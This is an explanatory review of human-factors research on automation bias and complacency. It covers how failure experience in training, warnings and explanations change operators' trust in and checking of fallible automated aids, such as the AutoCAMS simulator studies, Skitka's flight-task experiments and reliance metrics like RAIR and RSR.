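# Correcting the belief that machines do not err: failure experience and explanations of fallibility

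## The belief that machines do not err, and how its correction is measured

An automated aid is a system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include cockpit warning displays, programs that flag tumours on X-rays, and language models that people consult for advice. All of them make mistakes, but some users treat an aid as if it could not be wrong and stop checking it. Researchers have tried to correct that belief mainly by letting users experience the aid's failures, usually in training, and by explaining that the aid errs and why.

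Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a set of flight-simulator trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire other than the warning display. During the flight, the display falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually every pilot shut down an engine.

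Misplaced faith in the display is the obvious explanation, but the article raises the possibility that a pilot who has not followed events closely may suspect that he has fallen behind before he suspects the hardware. Telling such a pilot that displays can fail would not address the cause of his behaviour, because he never believed otherwise.

### The perfect automation schema

In 2002 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues described what researchers now call the perfect automation schema, the expectation that automation performs flawlessly. In psychology, a schema is an idea that people bring to a situation before they have much experience of it.

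Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues' *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) reports an experiment that gives a sense of how strong this belief is. Before searching 200 photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, some students learned that a computer program, the "contrast detector", would help them, and others that they would see a previous participant's answers. The instructions described both kinds of help as imperfect. Even so, the students predicted that the program would make about 14 errors in the 200 photographs (93 percent correct), compared with about 46 for the human (77 percent correct).

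Those forecasts fall short of perfection, and they compare a machine with a fellow participant, from whom the students may have expected little. To separate high expectations of machines from low expectations of peers, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, told participants in a simulated X-ray task that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert more than the AI and were about equally forgiving of failures by all three. It is therefore doubtful that people in general think machines are flawless, but some may, and researchers can use a questionnaire to identify them.

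*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire with two parts. The first measures high expectations, using statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The second measures all-or-none belief, the belief that an automated system either works perfectly or does not work at all, using statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. Scores on the two parts were only weakly related, and only all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after the aid made errors.

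Showing people a machine's mistakes to correct their overconfidence can make them too doubtful. A user with high expectations can see an error and expect a little less next time. For a user who thinks that a machine either works or is broken, one error moves it from one category to the other. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) defines the schema as high initial expectations combined with little forgiveness after a failure. People who expect a machine to be flawless give each error too much weight, so the schema may also explain why people so often underrate aids that are good but imperfect, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues noted in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025).

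### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Complacency means checking or monitoring an aid less than its real reliability warrants. An operator who ignores the instruments for an hour has been complacent even if nothing went wrong. Some researchers infer complacency only from a missed failure. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that this is close to circular, because it defines the cause by its supposed effect. They describe comparing how often people monitor an aid with how often they should instead. Eye-tracking studies fit this approach, since operators who miss an aid's errors also look less at the part of the screen that would reveal them.

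Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following an aid's wrong recommendation, as the pilots did. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not signal it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students work through a simplified flight task, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map always were. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average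 of 3.92 of them.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with about 84 for those without it. Discarding the aid would have removed the new errors but brought back a larger number of old ones. Researchers therefore need terms for relying on an aid too little as well as too much. Overreliance, or misuse, is accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. Underreliance, or disuse, is rejecting or ignoring its output when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the aid when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong.

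### Belief, trust and reliance

An inflated belief about a machine's performance can lead people to trust it and stop checking its output, but neither step is certain. Belief here means how well the user expects the aid to perform. Trust is an attitude, a readiness to count on the aid when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is what the user does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion.

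Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid was right 94 percent of the time, both in its prompts and in its recommendations, while the students put the figures at about 81 and 82 percent respectively. A correction aimed at overestimates of reliability would therefore have had little to correct. Students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, or if they thought that following it made their answers more accurate.

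Research on newer systems has found similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so self-report accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Merritt and others in which participants differed in how closely their estimates of an aid's reliability followed changes in its actual reliability. Those whose estimates followed it more closely were no better at the task or at spotting the aid's failures.

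An operator who knows that an aid can fail may still skip a check when busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reported that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training may still help without preventing bias entirely. Training that exposes people to an aid's failures does reduce complacency, and the kinds of training and instruction vary a good deal.

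### Warning, failure experience and explanation

The mildest intervention is a warning that the aid may fail, with no indication of when. The students who expected 93 percent accuracy from the contrast detector had received such a warning, and so had the students who followed four wrong instructions out of six. These experiments had no group without the warning, so it may have had some effect, but much overreliance remained despite it.

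Failure experience is first-hand exposure to an aid's errors, whether arranged by a trainer or encountered by chance. The user must find out that the aid was wrong, so someone who accepts a false diagnosis and never learns the truth has not had failure experience. Many experiments therefore include ground-truth feedback, in which participants see the correct answer after they decide.

A fallibility explanation is a statement of why, and ideally when, an aid errs. The contrast detector, for example, searched photographs for contrasts that suggested a human being. A warning would say only that it sometimes makes mistakes. An explanation would add that a shadow or a bush can produce similar contrast, which gives users something to look for in a particular photograph. In principle, this is its main advantage over a warning, which can only make users more doubtful about every result.

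Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, tested a lesson about error that does not fit these categories. All the students heard that the aid was imperfect. One group was told that they could verify its instructions, and another that they must. A third group was told that they must verify, and also that people tend to rely too heavily on such aids, what two kinds of error result and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the "can verify" group followed 3.84 on average, the "must verify" group 3.31 and the group that learned about the errors 2.59. Only the last group differed reliably from the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect, and no version of the training reduced omission errors. The explanation that helped was about the user's weakness, not about why this aid went wrong, so the result is not evidence for fallibility explanations.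 It does suggest that telling people to check is less effective than also telling them what they are likely to miss.

### Measuring a correction

The most direct measure of complacency is the share of relevant data that a person checks before accepting advice. Suppose an aid in a simulated chemical plant diagnoses a blocked valve, and four readings together would confirm or refute it. A trainee who opens three of them before acting has checked 75 percent. The measure works on every trial, including the many on which the aid is right. However, a person can look at a reading without giving it weight. Skitka's group took seriously the possibility that people who make commission errors see the contrary evidence and discount it, and a count of opened readings would score those people as careful.

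Error rates come closer to what matters. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the chance that a person errs when the aid is wrong, and disuse as the chance that a person errs when the aid is right. In the soldier task the figures were 27 and 13 percent. But a person who gives the same wrong answer as the aid might have reached it alone, and a person who agrees with correct advice may have needed no help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then set aside every case in which the first decision and the advice already agreed, because such a case cannot reveal whom the person relied on. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

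RAIR (relative AI reliance) = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both would equal 1 for an ideal user. An invented set of ten yes-or-no decisions illustrates them. The aid is right on seven, and the person working alone would be right on five. The last three columns give the number of correct final answers before any intervention, after a frightening warning, and after a correction that helps the person recognise the aid's errors.

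| First answer | Advice | Cases | Before | After a frightening warning | After a well-aimed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct final answers** | | 10 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| **Final answers that agree with the aid** | | 10 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| **RAIR** | | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
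| **RSR** | | | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

After the frightening warning, agreement with the aid drops from eight decisions to six because the person stops accepting good advice. RAIR drops sharply, and the score falls to five, which the person could have achieved alone. RSR does not change, because the person resists wrong advice no better than before. Someone who looked only at agreement could wrongly conclude that the warning had cured overreliance. The well-aimed correction also lowers agreement, from eight to seven, but this time because the person rejects a wrong answer they had accepted before.

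Something like the bad case happened in a real experiment. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Between two batches of reviews, most participants did a "debugging" exercise in which they examined eight pieces of AI advice, half of them wrong, and then learned which were wrong. Among these participants, agreement with the AI fell from 0.68 to 0.66, RAIR from 0.38 to 0.30 and RSR from 0.64 to 0.61. The declines in the two ratios could be chance, but accuracy fell significantly, from 0.67 to 0.63. Trust, measured by questionnaire, did not change significantly. The AI was wrong on only two reviews in each batch of ten, so each person's RSR rested on at most two decisions and should be read with some caution.

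A combined score can also mislead in the other direction. When an aid is right more often than it is wrong, simply following it more will raise the score, even without better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent), and nothing indicated that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

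The two ratios guard against this only when read together. A person who always switches to the aid's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never switches has the reverse. An intervention that raises RSR while lowering RAIR may have made people more stubborn without making them more discerning. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also formally separates how often people follow advice from how well they can tell cases apart. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Only ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show how people reached them.

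Asking people to decide before they see the advice may change how they respond to it. In the soldier task, misuse exceeded disuse when students saw the detector's verdict before they answered. In related experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues showed the verdict only after the students had answered, and later let them choose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their reward. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own answers. The two sets of experiments measured reliance differently, so the order may not explain the whole shift from misuse to disuse. If it explains much of the shift, the two-step method that RAIR and RSR require will understate overreliance among people who, like the pilots in the simulator, see the aid's verdict first.

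## Experiments that expose trainees to an aid's failures

Operators in a cockpit or control room usually see the aid's output first, so researchers who study this work record what the operators look at before acting. Much of the evidence on training with aid failures comes from a simulator that makes these records easy to collect.

### A spacecraft cabin with hidden readings

The simulator, AutoCAMS, runs on an ordinary computer and models a spacecraft's life-support system. Hockey and colleagues developed the original version to study how stress affects people doing complex work. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a modified version to study complacency.

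Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set limits. They normally do this automatically, but occasionally one develops a fault, such as a leak, a blocked valve or a defective sensor. A master alarm then comes on, and the operator clicks an icon to acknowledge it. Along with the alarm, an automated aid displays a diagnosis and a suggested sequence of actions. The operator must carry these out by controlling the failing subsystem by hand, opening a maintenance menu, choosing a repair and sending the order. If the diagnosis was correct, the repair takes effect after 60 seconds and the aid displays a success message. The operator then checks that every value is back within its limits and switches off the alarm.

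The aid can fail in two ways. If it misses a fault, no alarm comes on, and an operator who relies on the alarm makes an omission error. If it detects a fault but gives a false diagnosis, an operator who orders the suggested repair makes a commission error. Operators can catch both failures because they can see the raw data, including tank levels, gas flow rates and a graph of various values over the past four minutes. Suppose the oxygen reading is falling and the aid diagnoses a blocked valve. The oxygen flow rate would help the operator check this diagnosis, because a blocked valve would reduce the flow but a defective sensor would not.

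These data stay hidden until the operator clicks on a particular field, and they disappear again after ten seconds. In AutoCAMS the computer logs each click, whereas on an ordinary display a researcher cannot easily tell whether someone has read a gauge or merely had it in view. The researchers also work out which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis. For each fault, they calculate the share of these readings that the operator opened between the alarm and the repair order.

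While the alarm is silent, operators have no diagnosis to verify, and a fault could begin anywhere. To measure how closely operators watched the system in these periods, Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings they opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault. This count can show that one group watches the system more than another, but not that either group is complacent, because the researchers set no standard for how much operators should watch the system given the aid's reliability.

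Hiding the data may also have led the operators to check less than they would have with every gauge in view. A click takes more effort than a glance, and they had to record one value every minute and click as fast as possible on a symbol that appeared about once a minute as well. Two groups who face the same screen can still be compared, but the absolute amount of checking may differ in a real control room.

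### Training with false diagnoses

Earlier experiments had found that even one failure can sharply reduce people's trust in automation. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reasoned in 2006 that if excessive trust causes complacency, letting trainees experience failures should make them less complacent. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary of that experiment, some trainees received false diagnoses from the aid during practice, while the experimenters only told a control group that failures might occur. In the test that followed, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group.

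They did not, however, check more while the aid was silent. They had learned to question what the aid told them about a fault, but apparently still took its silence to mean there was no fault. This result came from an exploratory analysis, not a planned test of a prediction, so it needed testing in another experiment before anyone could rely on it.

A 2008 journal article from the same laboratory describes training of this kind with 24 participants. Exposure to rare failures significantly reduced complacency, measured by how much information participants opened to verify the aid's recommendations. The article concludes that the training is a suitable way to reduce the risk, though it might not eliminate it. Participants who followed a false recommendation had tended to check little, but some who checked incompletely still avoided the error. More checking therefore may not reduce commission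 errors by the same amount. The article is similar enough to the 2006 paper that both may describe the same participants, so counting them as independent confirmations would be unwise.

### Training with missed faults

Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students, 20 of them men, and paid each 40 euros. They excluded one who did not follow the instructions for detecting faults. On the first day the students spent four hours practising identifying and managing faults by hand, so a student who later failed to catch the aid's errors had at least learned how to do so.

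On the second day, the students learned to use the aid. The experimenters told all of them that it could fail and warned them to cross-check. The students then practised with ten faults over three 20-minute units. For half of them, the warned-only group, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults. For the others, the failure group, it missed two and correctly diagnosed the other eight. To make sure that the failure group noticed the two missed faults, the experimenters had the students write down each fault they found and gave them feedback after every unit.

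The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. The long initial run of correct responses gave participants time to become complacent before the aid first failed.

| What Bahner and colleagues measured | Warned-only group | Failure group |
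|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before faults 1 to 9, while the aid was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission errors at the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify diagnoses of faults 1 to 9 | 60% on average, with no significant difference between groups | 60% on average, with no significant difference between groups |
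| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | 74% overall, almost equally divided | 74% overall, almost equally divided |

Before the aid had missed anything in the test, the failure group was opening about a third more readings than the warned-only group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. More strikingly, most of the warned-only group made an omission error at the first fault the aid missed, letting the cabin reach a critical state without noticing the problem. Less than three hours earlier, they had heard that this could happen and that they should look out for it. Both groups had received the same warning, so the difference between them came from the training with failures.

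The groups were small. The percentages at the first missed fault fit eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, a total of 21 rather than 23. Even so, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, apparently because the warned-only group had learned from one real miss during the test what the failure group had learned in training.

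It is less certain that watching more is why the failure group caught the first fault the aid missed. If it were, people who caught the fault should have opened more readings beforehand than those who did not, but Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference. With so few participants, they could easily have missed one. The training may also have helped by teaching people which values to check, or how a fault looks when no alarm announces it, and a count of clicks would not measure that. The failure group had practised finding unannounced faults with feedback, so it may have gained skill as well as caution.

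### What the trainees did with the false diagnosis

Before the false diagnosis appeared, the aid had already missed two faults in every student's test and two more in the failure group's training. About 17 of the 23 still ordered the wrong repair.

How thoroughly students had verified earlier diagnoses best predicted whether they would follow the false one. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the false diagnosis opened an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who later followed it. How much the students had watched the system during silent periods made no difference, and those who followed the false diagnosis had made no more omission errors than the others. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. Finding no link among 23 people is weak evidence that none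 exists, but the data don't support the idea that a single complacent type of person commits both.

About 80 percent of those who followed the false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to refute it. The rest, three or four people, had opened all of them and still ordered the wrong repair. Failure experience that makes people look at more readings would not have helped this smaller group, because their problem was how they used the readings.

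Skitka had tried to find out which of these problems matters more by asking 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer, that of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01, so they did not favour the computer overall, as they would have if they discounted gauges in favour of computers. Most chose whichever source was more reliable.

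Skitka inferred that people make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, which fits the majority in the AutoCAMS experiment. But the students in the imaginary aircraft had both sources and their exact reliability in front of them and no other work to do, so they had little opportunity to overlook something or misjudge how far to trust it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) suggest that a commission error can result from checking too little, discounting what one has found, or looking at a reading without taking it in, though the last would be hard to detect in a log of clicks.

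### Why the lesson stays with the function that failed

Trainees who met false diagnoses went on to verify diagnoses more than before, and those who met missed faults went on to watch the silent system more. Neither group did more of the other kind of checking.

The AutoCAMS trainees seem to have judged the aid's two functions separately, which is surprising if failure experience works by correcting a general belief that the machine does not err. A trainee with one overall opinion of the aid should lower that opinion after any failure and then check everything more. The effect should be strongest for a trainee with all-or-none belief, who would consider an aid that missed two faults in ten to be broken.

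Participants also had good reason to trust the aid's diagnoses. In the missed-fault experiment, every diagnosis in training was correct, and so were the first eleven in the test. Before the false diagnosis, the failure group had seen 19 correct ones in a row and the warned-only group had seen 21. The failure group could learn from the two missed faults that the aid's silence might be misleading, but had no evidence that the aid was wrong when it did name a fault. Someone learning from experience alone might reasonably have concluded that its diagnoses were excellent.

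Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that differs from one function of a system to another, and Bahner and colleagues regard it as desirable. An operator whose trust follows the record of each function will not reject an aid's good diagnoses because its alarms are poor. But training with one kind of failure leaves people vulnerable to the others, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs.

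Research on simpler warning devices, which signal only whether something is wrong, supports a similar distinction. Meyer separates compliance, acting when the device gives a warning, from reliance in a narrow sense, taking no precautions when it does not. Several studies have found that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently, though researchers still dispute whether the two are fully independent. However, Muir and Moray found in 1996, using another process-control simulation, that distrust of one function spread to others. The separation in AutoCAMS might therefore depend on how distinct the functions appear to the operator. An alarm and a diagnosis are easy to tell apart because they give different information at different times.

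Half of the evidence for specificity is also a null result. With 23 students, the missed-fault experiment could have detected a large effect on the checking of diagnoses but might well have missed a modest one. No trainee in either experiment experienced both kinds of failure in training, so neither experiment tested the recommendation to include both.

### A direct comparison of the two failures

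In 2016 another team compared the two kinds of failure in an experiment with 45 people, who trained for three and a half hours in a simulated process-control environment. For some, the automation detected and diagnosed every fault correctly. For others it detected faults but gave false diagnoses, and for the rest it failed to detect faults. A week later all of them returned for a three-hour test that included both a false diagnosis and a missed fault.

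People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they then met a false diagnosis. This agrees with the Berlin result. A possible reason, given above, is that when an aid's only failures are missed faults, its diagnoses can look trustworthy. If so, training with a single kind of failure might sometimes do harm by strengthening confidence in everything else the aid does. Bahner and colleagues saw no sign of this, since their failure group made about as many commission errors as the warned-only group.

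The false diagnosis also led to many more errors than the missed fault, regardless of training. In AutoCAMS, too, 74 percent of students followed the false diagnosis, while about half missed the first unannounced fault and about a fifth missed the second. A likely explanation is that a fault the aid misses eventually becomes visible when a value drifts out of range, while a false diagnosis gives a busy operator an answer and a reason to stop looking. A trainer with time for only one kind of failure might therefore do better to choose false diagnoses, although training with missed faults has produced the more striking result so far.

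The different kinds of training left people with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. The team concluded only that failures in training have "some consequences".

### Teaching people about automation bias

Researchers in aviation tried to reduce the same errors by instruction. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, lessons about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors, but an order to verify did not. The experiment also tested whether a second person would help. Half of the crews were students working alone, and the other half were a pilot and a co-pilot who were both responsible for monitoring the displays. The experimenters also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to stand in for the other duties of a real flight.

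*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students working in pairs did no better than students working alone at catching an automated aid's failures. Averaged over all conditions, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. In a parallel simulator study, automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying in two-person crews, despite explicit training to verify the automation's output.

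The lessons about automation bias told students to monitor the system even when the aid gave no prompt, but they did not reduce omission errors. AutoCAMS training that included faults the aid missed reduced them a great deal. The two results are compatible. When a wrong instruction appears on the screen, someone who remembers the lesson can check it then. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the person to check, so they have to keep looking at the gauges while tracking a moving target with a joystick. Knowing that people tend to miss such events may not be enough to sustain that effort. Having missed one, or having had to find one without help, may be more effective because it gives the trainee a habit of looking.

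That explanation is plausible but untested. The two tasks differ in many ways, and none of these experiments directly compared instruction with failure experience. Skitka's students had a short practice session before the test, while the AutoCAMS trainees had a day of manual practice and an hour with the aid. The extra practice could account for some of the advantage of failure experience over instruction.

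### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote the review after working on the AutoCAMS experiments, so he knew their results. Whether those results support the statement depends on what "prevented" means.

The experiments support the review's statement if it means that training and instruction do not eliminate the errors, but the statement is wrong if it means that they have no effect. Two of the eleven students in the failure group still overlooked the first missed fault, and Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after the most successful lesson about automation bias. But that lesson reduced the number of wrong instructions followed by about a third, compared with telling students only that they could verify, and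 failure experience reduced omission errors at the first missed fault from 80 percent to 18 percent. People who read only the review's summary could easily conclude that training is useless.

General cautions, such as Skitka's order to verify and the AutoCAMS warning to cross-check, did little. The AutoCAMS warning left eight in ten students unprepared for the first fault the aid missed. The methods that worked either described the errors people were likely to make or let people experience such an error, but each of these methods reduced only one kind of error.

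It is harder to judge how far the gains would extend to working operators. The AutoCAMS groups had about a dozen students each, and each student saw only one false diagnosis in the missed-fault experiment, so a few people behaving differently could change the percentages considerably. The review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, which suggests that pilots and plant operators need help too. But they may not respond to training as students do, because two staged failures may have less effect on someone who has seen years of correct alarms.

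Another difficulty is that many real aids fail far less often than the one in the missed-fault experiment, which overlooked two of ten faults in training and failed on three of 14 in the test. The close watching that the training encouraged therefore suited the test. If an aid missed one fault in a hundred, a trainee who practised with ten faults would have only about a 10 percent chance of meeting a miss, so the trainer would have to stage one. Even a single staged miss would make the aid appear to miss faults ten times as often as it does. A trainee who took that rate literally would spend time watching for failures that hardly ever came, at the expense of other work. Bahner and colleagues did not report how the students performed on their two secondary tasks, so it is unclear how much the extra watching interfered with other work even in the simulator.

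## How one failure changes trust and checking

Operators keep learning about an aid after training, because each diagnosis it gives turns out to be right or wrong. The Berlin laboratory that ran the AutoCAMS experiments proposed an account of how these outcomes accumulate, then tested how a single failure affects people who have just started work.

### Two feedback loops

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes two feedback loops. In the first, when the aid gives correct advice, the operator trusts it a little more and puts a little less effort into checking. Since the advice was right, skipping a check does no harm, which makes the next one easier to skip. With an aid that is right 99 times in 100, someone who never checks will usually see dozens of good outcomes before a bad one.

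The second loop works in the opposite direction. When operators discover a failure, they trust the system less and resume checking. In AutoCAMS, an operator who accepts a false diagnosis finds out when the repair has no effect and the alarm stays red. Where errors are discovered months later or never, only the first loop operates.

The Berlin group expected a single failure to have a much larger effect than a single success, partly because of an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials and rated their trust after each one. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly and dropped sharply on the two trials when it failed.

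### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Failures were rare in the pasteurisation plant, so their novelty might explain their effect. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested aids that failed more often. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then 40 pairs, asking which picture in each pair they had seen before. Participants answered, saw an aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

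Trust fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct advice, so it took about three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. These changes did not differ detectably in size between the three levels of reliability. Trust fell most when the aid led someone to abandon a correct answer, and rose least when it confirmed one.

This looks like a bias against machines, but a perfectly sensible observer would show some of the same asymmetry. A model in Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, makes the reason clear. It represents average trust as a fraction:

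trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Here α stands for the user's good experiences and β for the bad ones, including whatever expectations the user brought along. A success adds an amount wₛ to α, and a failure adds an amount w_f to β. Suppose that the user gives both the same weight, w, and write D for α + β. Then:

rise after a success = wβ ÷ [D(D + w)]

fall after a failure = wα ÷ [D(D + w)]

A failure lowers trust α/β times as much as a success raises it. For a user whose trust is 0.9, that ratio is nine. This user already expects success, so they learn little from one.

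People do seem to go further than this. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that detected threats imperfectly, and found that w_f was generally larger than wₛ. In the model, the extra weight has a lasting effect. If r is the aid's reliability, trust eventually settles at:

r·wₛ ÷ [r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f]

Trust in an aid that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 0.90 if the user weighs successes and failures equally, but at 0.78 if the user weighs failures two and a half times as heavily. More experience will not correct the lower figure. The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four of the 39 reported very low trust almost all the time.

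How much extra weight people give failures may also depend on the system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict, from an AI's reported confidence, whether it was right, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. Errors changed people's baseline trust more than successes did when the AI was overconfident, and less when it was underconfident. People apparently gave more weight to the outcomes that showed how the AI's confidence was off, which is hard to explain as a fixed tendency to give failures more weight.

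### A failure at the start of operation

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the two loops on 88 engineering students. On the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand for about four hours. On the second day, they had to pass a test of these skills. On the third day, they were introduced to the aid, which in this version carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. It made no errors during a short practice trial, but the experimenters warned the students that it was not perfect and told them always to cross-check.

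The students then began the working session in four groups of 22. For two groups, the first diagnosis was false. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one that served as the test. The experimenters had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess that the session was about to end.

| False diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Students who followed the final false diagnosis |
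|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

Overall, 4.5 percent of the students who had experienced an early failure made a commission error, compared with 20.4 percent of those who had not. The difference is large but rests on only eleven errors. In the published test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is under 3 percent. In an exact test, which suits small counts better, it is about 5 percent. The result is more believable because the laboratory's earlier training experiments also found that failures made people check more.

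Unlike the failures in those experiments, this one came at the start of operation, after the students had finished practising with an aid that was always right. The experiment therefore shows what an early failure in real use might do, but an employer cannot count on one happening. A staged failure in training may have less effect if trainees see it as part of the exercise.

The number of correct diagnoses students saw before the final false one had no detectable effect on how many followed it. Six of the 44 students who had seen five correct diagnoses followed the false one, as did five of the 44 who had seen 20. If each success makes people a little more careless, the longer run should have produced more errors. These error rates therefore do not support the first loop, but the groups were small and the longest session lasted only two hours. Manzey and colleagues note in their fuller 2012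 account of the experiment that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

### Trust recovered while checking stayed high

The researchers tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked the full two hours. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, in a questionnaire that also asked about other parts of the simulator to make the purpose less obvious.

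Both groups began with high trust. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the final false diagnosis. In the other group, trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but stayed below the first group's. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

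Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. But the students gave their last rating before the second failure after only 15 correct diagnoses, so the figure is partly an extrapolation. It is much higher than the roughly three in the picture-recognition task. A false diagnosis from an aid that controls a life-support system may reduce trust more than a bad hint about a photograph.

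Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. This gap lasted throughout the session even as trust recovered, so anyone who had measured only trust would have thought that the effect of the failure was fading.

It is less certain that the extra checking prevented the errors. The researchers compared checking only in the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, where there were three commission errors without an early failure and two with one. Most of the difference in errors came from the groups that received five correct diagnoses, where there were six without an early failure and none with one. The early failure may have made those students more alert in a way that the number of readings they opened does not measure.

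Neither group checked significantly less as the session went on, contrary to what the first loop would predict. In another experiment in the 2012 article, students who used the aid for two hours did check less over time, but they mainly skipped readings that were useful but not essential. They still opened about 93.5 percent of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students had become more efficient because they had learned which readings they could do without.

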